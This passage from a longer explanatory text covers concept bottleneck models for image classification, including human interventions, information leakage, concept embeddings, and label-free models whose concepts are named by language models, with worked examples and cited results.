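Some questions also take more expertise to answer than others. A layperson can spot a fracture or a medical device in a chest X-ray, but other findings need a radiologist. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) uses a learned policy to decide which concept to ask about, and tests it on chest X-rays as well as bird photos and knee X-rays.

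All of these experiments used recorded labels in place of people. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), real participants made the corrections, and the results were much less encouraging. The model's accuracy fell when experts intervened and when laypeople intervened on an accurate model. It rose only when laypeople intervened on an inaccurate one. The laypeople who used the accurate model marked concepts as present less precisely than the model did, so some of their corrections introduced new mistakes. Some participants also seemed to try out different values to explore the model rather than to correct it.

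Corrections from recorded labels can also introduce errors. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that mild interventions raised a newer model's accuracy on CUB from 76.5% to 83.2%. The interventions fixed 61% of the model's mistakes but made about 10% of its correct predictions wrong.

This evidence supports using interventions to supply accurate concept values when they are available. It does not yet support the claim that a radiologist can reliably improve a good model by overriding its concept values. Koh and colleagues suggested that a radiologist and a model might do better together than either alone, but said that showing this would need careful studies with people.

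### Birds on the wrong background

To test whether concepts keep a network from relying on the background, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training images, each species had its own type of background. For the test images, they shuffled the backgrounds among species, so black-billed cuckoos that had always appeared on forest paths might now appear in coffee shops.

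| Network | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 62.7% | |
| Joint | 48.2% | 6.9% |
| Sequential | 49.6% | 7.2% |
| Independent | 48.2% | 7.2% |

This is because several species share each concept. After the majority vote, Koh and colleagues kept only attributes that at least ten species had. "Black wings" therefore appeared on at least ten types of background, so a forest path was poor evidence of black wings.

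But the bottleneck models still misidentified the species in almost half the photographs, and they made roughly twice as many concept errors as on ordinary photographs. A network can still partly rely on the background, because every photograph of a species has the same 112 labels. If it recognises the forest path, it can infer that the bird is a cuckoo and predict the cuckoo's attributes. The test is deliberately extreme, and Koh and colleagues caution that other sets of concepts might not make a model more robust.

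### Words without a precedent

A concept bottleneck model compares the input with named properties, whereas k-NN compares it with stored cases. The two are nonetheless closely related when each class has a single list of concept values. The method in *Zero Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes* (2014) starts from such lists, with "big and gray" for whales as an example. If s is the list of scores for an image and a the list for a class, the squared distance between them is

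‖s − a‖² = ‖s‖² − 2a·s + ‖a‖²

The first term is the same for every class, so the nearest class is the one with the highest value of 2a·s − ‖a‖². This is a linear layer with weights 2a and bias −‖a‖² for each class. A linear f can therefore act as a 1-NN classifier that stores descriptions instead of photographs.

In the woodpecker example, the descriptions might be (1, 1, 0) for woodpecker and (1, 0, 0) for cardinal. The squared distances from the original scores are 0.51 and 0.11, so cardinal is nearest. After the correction they are 0.02 and 1.02, so woodpecker is nearest. Training does not make f choose the nearest description, and the example's weights of 2, 3 and −1 do not follow that rule, because a missing stripe lowers the woodpecker score more than a missing red head does.

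Even when f follows the rule, an explanation such as "striped back, 0.3" gives the network's prediction about the back without showing another photograph for which it made the same prediction. A ProtoPNet user can compare two patches and decide that they look different, but a user of the concept bottleneck model can only compare the word with the image. If the word is wrong, nothing in the explanation indicates why.

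*Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) uses stored cases only to detect and correct a concept bottleneck model's mistakes. Its method stores images on which the model made mistakes, along with the corrections people supplied. When the encoding of a new image is close to that of a stored mistake, the method can warn the user or apply the old correction automatically. The stored cases determine which concept scores to change, and the model still predicts the class from the concept scores.

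### 3,050 weights for a knee and 22,400 for a bird

Most interpretable networks reach a decision by adding up weighted features and differ mainly in what the features are, as Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee (2021) observed in *Towards Fully Interpretable Deep Neural Networks*. The bird model fits this description, but the knee model does not. Its f is a three-layer network with 50 units in each of the first two layers, which gives

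10 × 50 + 50 × 50 + 50 × 1 = 3,050 weights

not counting constants. Since the layers are not linear, the effect of a bone spur on the grade depends on the other nine scores, and no single weight expresses it. A user can change a score and see what happens to the grade, but cannot do the sum by hand.

Koh and colleagues also tried a linear f for the knee task, which needs only ten weights. Its accuracy was similar before any corrections, but corrections helped it less, and the researchers could not explain why. The linear f seems clearly preferable for someone who wants to read the model's reasoning without intervening.

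The bird model has one linear layer with 112 × 200 = 22,400 weights. This is far fewer than ProtoPNet's 400,000, but about 20 times PIP-Net's number of non-zero weights. Koh and colleagues did nothing to make the layer sparse. Checking one species takes 112 multiplications.

Using logits as inputs makes the sum harder to follow. In the woodpecker example, a probability of 0.1 for "forked tail" subtracts 0.1 points from woodpecker's total. The corresponding logit is −2.2, which adds 2.2 points when multiplied by the weight of −1. Each bird lacks most of the 112 attributes, so absent attributes can contribute a large part of a species' total. Koh and colleagues trained one joint model that used probabilities instead. It responded better to interventions, but its error was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% when using logits.

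### Weights that change with the image

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, had taken a different approach two years earlier. Their self-explaining neural network keeps a short weighted sum, but a second network computes new weights for every input:

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Here h scores the concepts and θ supplies the weights. One photograph of a woodpecker might get weights of 2, 3 and −1, and the next might get 2, 0 and 1. A user can quickly check either sum, but cannot apply what they learned from the first explanation to the second photograph.

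Without further restrictions, θ could do all the work. If every concept score were always 1, the "weights" would simply be the output of an ordinary network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola recognise this and add a penalty that makes the weights behave like real ones when the image changes slightly. With a single concept, the problem looks like this. If the weight happens to equal the score, then f = h × h. At h = 3, the explanation gives a weight of 3, but the slope of h² at that point is 6, so raising the score slightly has twice the stated effect. The penalty is the size of the difference

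∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)

where ∇f(x) is how the prediction really changes with each pixel, J(x) is how the concept scores change with each pixel, and the product is the change that the stated weights imply.

Accuracy on handwritten digits was 99.1% without the penalty and 98.7% with the strongest version. When the input was changed slightly, the explanations also changed much less than those of methods applied after training. Some advantage was to be expected, since the penalty trains the network for this kind of stability. The guarantee is also local, so a user can trust the weights for little more than small changes to the given image. SIC's encoder, whose weights also vary with the input, has no such penalty.

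The concepts in these experiments had no names. The network learned them by reconstructing the image, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola illustrated each with the training images that scored highest on it, much as PIP-Net does. One digit concept seemed to represent diagonal strokes, mostly from sevens. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola note that nearest-neighbour classifiers belong to the same family of functions. Li and colleagues' digit classifier also belongs to this family, with distances to prototypes as its concepts and fixed weights.

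Learned concepts need not match the ones that experts use. Koh and colleagues trained a self-explaining network on the knee X-rays and probed it for the radiologists' ten concepts. The error was 0.68, the same as for an ordinary network and well above the bottleneck models' 0.53.

### Concepts as axes

In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) gave concepts a fixed place inside a network without making the prediction pass through them. Their module replaces a standard normalisation layer. It first whitens the latent space by centring the values, giving every axis the same spread and removing correlations between axes. It then rotates the space so that images of each concept score as high as possible on an axis reserved for that concept.

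Suppose that, in a two-dimensional whitened space, images of beds average (1, 1) and images of aeroplanes average (−1, 1). Rotating the space by 45 degrees moves these averages to (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41), so the first axis measures "bed" and the second "aeroplane". The rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so only the whitening can change an image's nearest neighbours.

The concept examples can come from a separate dataset. Chen, Bei and Rudin classified photographs of places such as bedrooms and airfields, and took their concepts from cropped pictures of everyday objects. With each of four encoders, accuracy stayed within one point of the original network after one extra pass through the training data. In a ResNet-18, the average cosine similarity between images of different concepts fell from about 0.74 to 0.05. Adding a loss for classifying the concepts, without whitening, left the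 similarity at 0.74, so a network can learn to classify concepts while their directions in the latent space still overlap heavily.

The small loss of accuracy is not very surprising, because Chen, Bei and Rudin named between three and seven axes in their experiments, and the later layers could still use all the unnamed ones. To test whether a named axis mattered, they shuffled its values between images and divided the network's loss after shuffling by its loss before. A ratio of 1 means that the axis contributed nothing. "Aeroplane" had a ratio well above 1 for airfields and about 1 for bedrooms. The ratio measures a concept's importance across many images, but it does not explain how one photograph got its label.

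An axis can also have a misleading name. When the module replaced an early layer, the images that scored highest on the "aeroplane" axis were white or grey objects on blue backgrounds, and the "bed" axis responded to warm colours. In a late layer, the top images showed aeroplanes and beds. Removing all correlation may be too strict for concepts that naturally occur together, such as "aeroplane" and "sky". Chen, Bei and Rudin suggest giving related concepts a shared group of axes instead.

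## Concept embeddings and the dispute over leakage

Leakage is information in a concept score that the concept's name does not cover. It can help a network identify a species, and researchers disagree about whether to remove it or use it.

Suppose crows and grackles both have black wings, but the gloss on a grackle's feathers makes the network less certain. It scores "black wing" 0.95 for crows and 0.70 for grackles. If s is the score, let the final step compute crow's lead over grackle as

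20s − 16.5

The lead is 2.5 for crows and −2.5 for grackles, so the softmax gives the correct species a probability of 92% both times. An explanation would list "black wing" as the reason for both answers. A birdwatcher who sees that the grackle's wing is black can correct the "black wing" score from 0.70 to 1, but this removes the difference that the network relied on. The lead rises to 3.5, and the network predicts crow with a probability of 97%.

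### How much one score can carry

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for leakage by training versions of Koh and colleagues' knee models that each kept only one of the ten concepts. They compared each version with a predictor that received only the true value of the same concept. The table gives the error (RMSE) in the predicted arthritis grade.

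| Source of the prediction | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| True concept values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Joint model | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential model | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent model | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |

The joint model did almost as well with one concept as with ten. A single continuous score can encode an estimate of the grade itself, and joint training rewards the network for encoding one. Margeloiu and colleagues consider the sequential models about as good as the true values. But the sequential models had lower error for nine of the ten concepts and equal error for the other, so they probably passed on a little extra information too.

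Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps for the concept scores on CUB. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and no saliency method highlighted the leg for "leg colour", even in the independent model. This evidence is weaker because, as they acknowledge, saliency methods may not suit concept scores.

Leakage can occur in sequential training even though the concept scores are trained without the class labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to score the remaining images on "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the true value of both concepts was always "no". A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. It reached 69% accuracy, compared with the 50% expected if the scores carried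 no information beyond the true concept values.

The scores were useful because a network's confidence depends on an image's distance from the decision boundary. A 9 may look slightly more like a 4 than a 0 does, so its "is a 4" score can be higher even though the answer is "no" for both. That score had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction along which the images varied most, and position along that direction alone separated odd from even digits 86% of the time.

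In another of their experiments, the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive. A joint model had concepts for only two of the numbers. A predictor given only the true values of those two concepts ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case 87.5% of the time. The joint model did so 99.9% of the time, so its two scores must have carried information about the third number. Adding a spare, unlabelled score did not help, because it did not reliably represent the missing concept.

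One remedy for leakage is to round each concept score to 0 or 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that rounding lowered accuracy to about 50% on artificial data, as expected when the concepts carry no information about the label. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can capture a lot about the images. Twenty yes-or-no answers can form over a million patterns, enough to encode 200 species even if the individual answers are meaningless.

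Mahinpei and colleagues also tested concept whitening, which removes correlations between a network's axes. They could still predict each concept from the other concepts' axes. This is possible because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if v is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, v and v² have a correlation of zero, although v determines v².

### Two vectors for every concept

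Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues gave each concept more room instead of less in *Concept Embedding Models* (2022). For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a probability p that the concept is present. These vectors are the embeddings. The network then passes on the mixture

p × (present vector) + (1 − p) × (absent vector)

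and a linear layer turns the mixtures for all the concepts into a logit for each species. An intervention sets p to 1 or 0, which swaps the mixture for the present or absent vector. With vectors of two numbers, the grackle and the crow might look like this:

| Photograph | p for "black wing" | Present vector | Absent vector | Mixture | After setting p to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grackle | 0.70 | (2, 1) | (−1, 0) | (1.10, 0.70) | (2, 1) |
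| Crow | 0.95 | (2, −1) | (−1, 0) | (1.85, −0.95) | (2, −1) |

Suppose the linear layer computes crow's lead as −2 times the second number. The lead is −1.4 for the grackle and 1.9 for the crow, so both predictions are right. After the corrections, the leads are −2 and 2. The same correction that caused an error in the network with a single score makes both predictions more certain here, because the two birds' present vectors still differ.

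Concept embeddings make the weights much harder to interpret. In the single-score version, raising "black wing" by 0.1 always added 2 points to crow's lead. With embeddings, raising p favours grackle in one photograph and crow in the other, although the weights are the same. The weight of −2 multiplies an unnamed number that the network computes afresh for each image. A user sees "black wing, 0.70", but the final step does not receive that value. With 16 numbers per concept, 112 concepts and 200 species, the linear layer also has 358,400 weights, compared with 22,400 in Koh and colleagues' bird model.

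The main advantage is accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on CUB and AwA2 (37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal), using both the full lists of concepts and much shorter ones.

| Method | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
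|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck with yes-or-no scores | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Concept embeddings | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Ordinary network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |

The embeddings hardly help when the concept list is complete, but with only nine concepts for animals they add almost 24 points of accuracy. They also beat a linear classifier given the true values of all nine, so much of their accuracy must come from information outside the named concepts. The drop on birds is harder to interpret, because the ordinary network, which uses no concepts, also lost almost four points between the two CUB columns.

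### Corrections that spread to other variables

A standard bottleneck treats each correction separately, so a birdwatcher who corrects "black wing" may have to correct "black back" as well. Stochastic concept bottleneck models, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues introduced in 2024, predict how the concepts vary together. They treat the concepts' logits as a joint normal distribution with a mean for each concept and a covariance for each pair. When a user changes one logit, the expected value of another changes by

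(covariance of the two / variance of the corrected one) × (size of the correction)

Suppose the logits for "black wing" and "black back" each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. If a correction raises the "black wing" logit from −0.5 to 2, the "black back" logit rises by 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 points. If it started at −0.2, the probability of a black back goes from 45% to 86% without a second correction.

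These models pass on only yes-or-no concept values, so they lose as much accuracy as a yes-or-no bottleneck when concepts are missing. On CUB with 22 concepts, the stochastic model reached 49.0% accuracy. Marcou and colleagues raised accuracy to 68.2% by adding 20 unnamed residual variables, which can carry information the named concepts leave out. The residual variables share a joint distribution with the concepts, so correcting a concept can change them too.

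Residual variables can also make concept corrections useless. When Marcou and colleagues increased the number of residual variables to 500, correcting the concepts left accuracy almost unchanged, because the final step could use the residual variables instead. Corrections improved accuracy again when they added a loss that penalized wrong predictions made with all the concepts set to their true values. The network scored concepts about equally well with and without this loss, so the problem was in how the final step used the scores.

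### Measuring leakage and reducing it

Two groups, led by Parisini and by Makonnen, proposed ways to measure leakage with information theory in 2025. Their measures use mutual information, written I(A; B), which is how many bits A reveals about B on average. A concept has task leakage if its score reveals more about the class than its true value does:

I(score; class) > I(true value; class)

If crows and grackles are equally common, telling them apart takes one bit of information. The true value of "black wing" gives none of it, since it is "yes" for both species. The scores of 0.95 and 0.70 give all of it, so the leakage is one bit. The measures also cover inter-concept leakage, where the score for one concept gives more information about a second concept than the first concept's true value does.

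This definition of leakage depends on the labels. If grackle wings are a little less black than crow wings, part of that bit is information about wing colour that a yes-or-no label cannot express. Researchers also have to estimate the mutual information for vectors because they cannot calculate it exactly.

In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce leakage during training by penalizing the information that the concept layer keeps about the image, while still rewarding information about the class. They measured the effect with an impurity score, which is higher when individual concepts carry information about others. The table gives their results on CUB for the version that estimates the information directly. The autoregressive model predicts its concepts in sequence, using the earlier concepts to predict each new one.

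| Model | Impurity without penalty | Impurity with penalty | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | 4.69 | 2.00 | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| Concept embeddings trained for interventions | 8.74 | 6.07 | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| Autoregressive bottleneck | 3.90 | 2.72 | 76.1% | 77.4% |

The embeddings have more than twice the impurity of the autoregressive model at about the same accuracy, so a network with a complete list of concepts does not need high leakage to do well. But when Galliamov and colleagues made the list incomplete by removing the half of the concepts that mattered most for the class, the joint model's impurity rose to 16.29, or 13.23 with the penalty.

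It is unclear why the penalty works. It should make the concepts keep less information about the image, but the group found that the plain bottleneck models kept less than the penalised ones. They say this is because plain models discard useful information along with the rest. Their results on corrections are also hard to reconcile. They report that accuracy rises steadily as they correct more concepts in the penalised models. Yet the average accuracy they report for the penalised joint model over the stages of correction is 64.6%, which is higher than the plain model's 54.4% but well below the penalised model's own 72.6% without corrections.

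Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, examined the encoder's filters instead of the scores. They sorted the filters of one layer into 16 groups that respond to similar images, then measured their coherence and coverage. Coherence is the extent to which the filters in a group favour the same concept, and coverage is the extent to which the filters relevant to a concept fall in one group. The integrity score is the square root of the product of the two, so a network needs both to score well.

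On CUB, a plain bottleneck scored 0.50, concept embeddings 0.36, and a bottleneck with an added loss for well-separated groups 0.62. The embeddings formed more coherent groups than the plain model but spread each concept across several groups. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, concept embeddings scored slightly higher than the plain model. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the added loss optimizes something close to what the score measures.

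Integrity also doesn't rule out leakage, since a tidy group of filters for "black wing" could still respond to the branch. In a more direct warning from the paper, the researchers masked parts of a green violetear, a hummingbird, and the logits of several concepts that depend on those parts rose instead of falling. The network still identified the species correctly.

### The case for keeping some leakage

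Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that trying to remove all leakage makes these networks impractical. In practice, lists of concepts are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. If a list for animals lacks "scales", a network that uses only the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. It can recover the lost accuracy only if other information about the image reaches the final step, which is leakage by definition.

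He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let X be the image, Y the class and C the true concept values. Each concept's representation has a part that a correction changes and a remainder, and R stands for all the remainders together. The first condition, sufficiency, is

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

which means that the remainders hold everything the image reveals about the class beyond the named concepts. The second condition, localisation, is that whatever a concept contributes to predicting the class lies in the part that a correction changes. In the embedding example, the first number of the vector records whether the wing is black, and the second separates crows from grackles whether or not anyone corrects the concept.

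To encourage sufficiency, he trains the network with the same kind of loss that Marcou and colleagues later used, which penalises wrong predictions when every concept has its true value. The reason is short. With a suitable final step, the lowest value this loss can reach is the uncertainty about the class that remains given C and R:

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

Training cannot change H(Y | C), so it can lower the loss only by raising I(Y; R | C), the quantity in the first condition. The proof assumes localisation, which this derivation does not guarantee. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that networks tend to learn localisation anyway, because reading a concept from where the correction puts it is simpler than storing it again elsewhere.

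His main experiment used CUB with 22 concepts. He compared an independent bottleneck with a hybrid model that has the same 22 scores plus 500 unnamed numbers.

| Measure | Independent bottleneck | Hybrid model with the added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without corrections | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept accuracy (AUC) | 93.9% | 93.7% |

The hybrid also stayed ahead as he corrected concepts. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in the two models and found that 4.31 of them matched on average. Two independent bottlenecks from different random starts shared 4.45, while a hybrid without the added loss shared only 2.01 with the independent model. So the added loss apparently made the hybrid rely on the named concepts much as the bottleneck did.

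This disproves the claim that leakage always ruins interventions. But with 22 concepts, corrections hardly helped three kinds of model: joint models that pass on logits, hybrids with many unnamed numbers, and concept embeddings trained without simulated corrections. Training normally simulates corrections for concept embeddings by replacing a random quarter of the predicted concepts with their true values. The added loss made corrections effective in all three kinds of model.

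Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can severely weaken interventions when new images differ from the training images. He sets aside the concern that leaked information may come from spurious cues, such as the background, because all neural networks share that problem. They do, but researchers built bottlenecks partly to avoid such cues.

### Corrections that stop partway

The added loss covers only the case in which someone corrects every concept, but a radiologist or birdwatcher would usually correct just a few. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) studies these partial corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored the paper, which substantially qualifies his earlier argument.

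They prove that his two conditions do not prevent harm. Localisation can hold exactly and sufficiency almost exactly, and correcting the concepts can still increase the expected error by any amount. A hybrid model shows how a correction can backfire. Let crow's lead over grackle be

4 × (score for "black wing") + u

where u is an unnamed number. In one photograph of a grackle, the network wrongly scores "black wing" 0.3, and u is −2. The lead is −0.8, so the prediction is right. Correcting the score to 1 raises the lead to 2, and the network now predicts crow. The value of u suited the mistaken score, and the correction left it unchanged.

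The theorem concerns constructed cases, so it does not show how often this happens. To find out, Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on CUB with 80 different sets of 50 concepts. They corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders and compared the average loss at each stage with the loss before any corrections. They also tested a second loss, which penalises any single correction that makes a prediction worse.

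| Training | Change in loss after all corrections | Largest increase along the way | Orders with a harmful stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss for full correction | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% |
| Both losses | not given here | 0.0004 | 51.4% |

Without either loss term, correcting all the concepts increased the loss by 0.0198. The term for full correction fixed that, but in nine out of ten correction orders, the loss still rose at least slightly above its uncorrected level at some stage. The largest increase was small, averaging about a quarter of the earlier 0.0198. These figures are averages over many photographs, so individual predictions could worsen much more.

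Harm was more common when the concepts explained less of the class, which is when leakage is most useful. Accuracy without corrections stayed at about 78% in all three versions, so the second loss hardly reduced it. The experiments cover only hybrid models with perfectly accurate corrections, and concept embeddings might behave differently.

### Responding to correction and meaning only the name

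Much of the dispute comes from a difference in aims. Espinosa Zarlenga mostly judges networks by whether their predictions improve when a person corrects their concepts, while Mahinpei and colleagues worry more about whether each score reflects only its named concept.

A network can learn to respond to corrections without predicting the concepts accurately. In one experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 internal units of an ordinary network to stand for the 22 bird concepts. He trained the network only to classify well when the concepts' true values replaced the units' own, and never penalised the units for predicting the concepts wrongly. The network learned to respond to corrections, although the units' own values matched the concepts with an AUC of only 80.8%. In Verghese and colleagues' experiments, the loss for full correction raised the average squared error of the concept scores from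 0.141 to 0.156, and adding the second loss reduced it to 0.146.

Someone who works with the network and can supply accurate concept values may reasonably care most about how it responds to corrections, but someone who has to justify or contest a single decision needs scores that explain that decision. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a network without leakage can explain its predictions only partially. This seems wrong for a bottleneck with yes-or-no scores and a linear final step. The listed concepts fully explain that network's predictions, although more of the predictions are wrong because the list doesn't fully explain the true species.

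Comparing the five largest weights does not show whether the named concepts determined the prediction either, because 500 unnamed numbers with smaller weights can together outweigh five named concepts. If a hybrid model has a linear final step, a user can check this directly by adding up the points from the named concepts and from the unnamed numbers separately, and seeing whether the named concepts alone would have led to the same species. Concept embeddings do not allow this check, because each vector mixes the named concept with other information.

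## Concepts named by language models, and bottlenecks inside them

Labelling concepts by hand is impractical for very large datasets. ImageNet has over a million photographs, so labelling each one for 4,500 concepts would take billions of judgements. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) replaces hand labelling with two existing models. The language model GPT-3 proposes the concepts. CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, then scores how well each concept fits each image.

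### From a class name to a sparse layer

The method converts a trained image network and leaves its encoder unchanged. For each class, Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and its broader categories. The answers for "scuba diver" included "flippers" and "a diving tank". For birds, they asked only for the important features.

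They then filtered the list. For CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include cars, dogs and horses, five filters reduced 177 concepts to 142:

| What the filter removes | Rule | Example | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long phrases | Over 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Class names | Text similarity to a class above 0.85 | "a car" | 164 |
| Duplicates | Text similarity to another concept above 0.9 | "4 wheels" | 154 |
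| Concepts missing from the images | Low CLIP scores even for the best matches | "legs" | 147 |
| Concepts the network learned badly | Similarity to CLIP's scores below 0.45 | "a coffee mug" | 142 |

Without the filters, the three largest weights for "automobile" belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car", which don't explain the prediction. But the filters also removed "legs", which is odd for a collection full of dogs and horses. The fourth filter tests whether CLIP responds to a phrase, which can differ from whether the images show the thing.

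CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and the dot product of their outputs is high when a phrase fits an image. Oikarinen and colleagues computed this score for every training image and concept. They then trained a projection, a linear layer that turns the original encoder's output into one score per concept, so that its scores rise and fall across the images as CLIP's do. To compare the two lists of scores for a concept, they shifted and scaled each to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cubed every entry, and took the cosine of the angle between the lists.

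Suppose that, apart from scale, CLIP's list for "a red head" over four images is (2, −1, 0, −1) and the projection's is (2, 0, −1, −1). Their ordinary cosine is 0.83. After cubing, the lists are (8, −1, 0, −1) and (8, 0, −1, −1), and the cosine is 0.98. Cubing therefore makes the similarity depend mostly on agreement over the images that show the concept most clearly.

The last step fits a linear layer from concepts to classes by minimising

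E + λ [α Σ |w| + (1 − α) ½ Σ w²]

where E is the cross-entropy and the sums cover all the weights. This penalty is called the elastic net. With α = 0.99, it consists almost entirely of the absolute values, which push most weights to exactly zero. Oikarinen and colleagues chose λ so that each class kept 25 to 35 non-zero weights. Their ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts and 1,000 classes, and 34,550 of its 4.5 million weights are not zero.

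A user can correct the model's concept scores, as in an ordinary concept bottleneck. In one photograph, the model classified a strainer as a poke bonnet, and setting the score for "a hat" to zero fixed the prediction. Oikarinen and colleagues also edited ten weights by hand, which corrected 38 predictions on the validation images and made 17 correct ones wrong.

The explanations depend partly on chance, however. When the group asked GPT-3 for a new list of ImageNet concepts, accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, but the main concepts listed for the same photograph could be quite different. Each explanation correctly describes its own model's final layer, so neither can be taken as the reason the photograph shows a strainer.

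### Converting a network with or without a residual

Post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou introduced in 2022, also convert a trained network. They represent each concept as a direction in the encoder's latent space, found either by separating labelled examples that show the concept from examples that do not, or by using CLIP's text encoder. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the first method still requires concept labels, and the second works only if the network's encoder is CLIP's own.

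The table compares these models, without any unnamed parts, with the label-free ones. The post-hoc figures for the two CIFAR datasets come from the version that uses CLIP.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Ordinary network, sparse final layer | Post-hoc bottleneck | Label-free bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 83.0% | 84.5% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 58.3% | 56.0% | 65.1% |
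| CUB | 76.7% | 76.0% | 59.6% | 74.3% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 48.6% | 38.5% | | 43.7% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 74.4% | | 72.0% |

The label-free models are two to five percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks. For the birds, the method needed no concept labels, but it relied on an encoder already trained to identify the 200 species.

To recover lost accuracy, a post-hoc model can add a residual, a second set of weights that connects the encoder's output directly to the classes. As in hybrid models, the compromise is that the residual does not correspond to named concepts and can outweigh them. Oikarinen and colleagues use no residual, so their concept scores fully account for each prediction.

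### Why random concepts can work

Concept scores need to measure what their names suggest, as well as account for the whole prediction. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) cites an earlier finding that, when there are many concepts, randomly chosen ones can give nearly as high an accuracy as carefully chosen ones, and proves a result that helps explain this.

Imagine an encoder with two outputs, z₁ and z₂, and a classifier that computes crow's lead over grackle as z₁ − z₂. Now add two "concepts" with arbitrary weights:

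striped = z₁ + z₂

loud = z₁ − 2z₂

A final layer with weights of 1/3 and 2/3 gives (striped + 2 × loud)/3 = z₁ − z₂. The new network makes exactly the same predictions as the old one, and its explanations attribute them to stripes and loudness.

For an encoder with d outputs and k concepts with random weights, Srivastava and colleagues show that the best final layer can copy a linear classifier with an expected squared error of at most

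λₘₐₓ (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²

as long as k is less than d. Here w is the list of weights in the original classifier, and λₘₐₓ is the largest variance of the encoder's output in any direction. With 512 outputs, 256 random concepts halve this bound, and 512 reduce the error to zero.

The label-free ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts and an encoder with 2,048 outputs, so a dense final layer on 4,505 random scores computed from those outputs could copy the ordinary network perfectly. High accuracy with a dense final layer is therefore no evidence that GPT-3's concepts are meaningful, although they may be.

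### Five concepts per class

Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), the number of non-zero weights in the final layer divided by the number of classes. The label-free ImageNet model has an NEC of about 35. In a dense layer, the NEC equals the total number of concepts.

Their own model, VLG-CBM, also starts from concepts that a language model proposes. It replaces CLIP with Grounding DINO, a detector that draws a box around anything that matches a phrase. A concept counts as present if the detector finds it with a confidence above 0.15, and concepts it never finds are dropped. This should remove phrases such as "loud music", which appeared in an earlier label-free model. Srivastava and colleagues train the concept layer on the resulting yes-or-no labels, fit a sparse final layer, and remove the smallest weights until the NEC is exactly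 five.

These are the accuracies at an NEC of five:

| Model | CUB, CLIP encoder | CUB, encoder trained on the species | ImageNet, CLIP encoder | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random concept layer | 25.4% | 68.9% | 18.0% | 41.5% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 31.4% | 53.5% | 52.9% | 60.3% |
| VLG-CBM | 60.4% | 75.8% | 59.7% | 73.2% |

VLG-CBM does best in every column, and its 75.8% on birds is less than a percentage point below the ordinary network. With the CLIP encoder, limiting the NEC also shows clearly that the random concepts perform worse.

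The second column is harder to reconcile with Srivastava and colleagues' claim that a small NEC controls leakage. If the encoder can already distinguish the species, random concepts reach 68.9%, 15 points more than the label-free model and only seven less than VLG-CBM. Training can select from 512 random scores, so for each species it can probably find about five that happen to separate it from the others. A small NEC keeps the explanation short, but checking whether the names are right requires a separate test.

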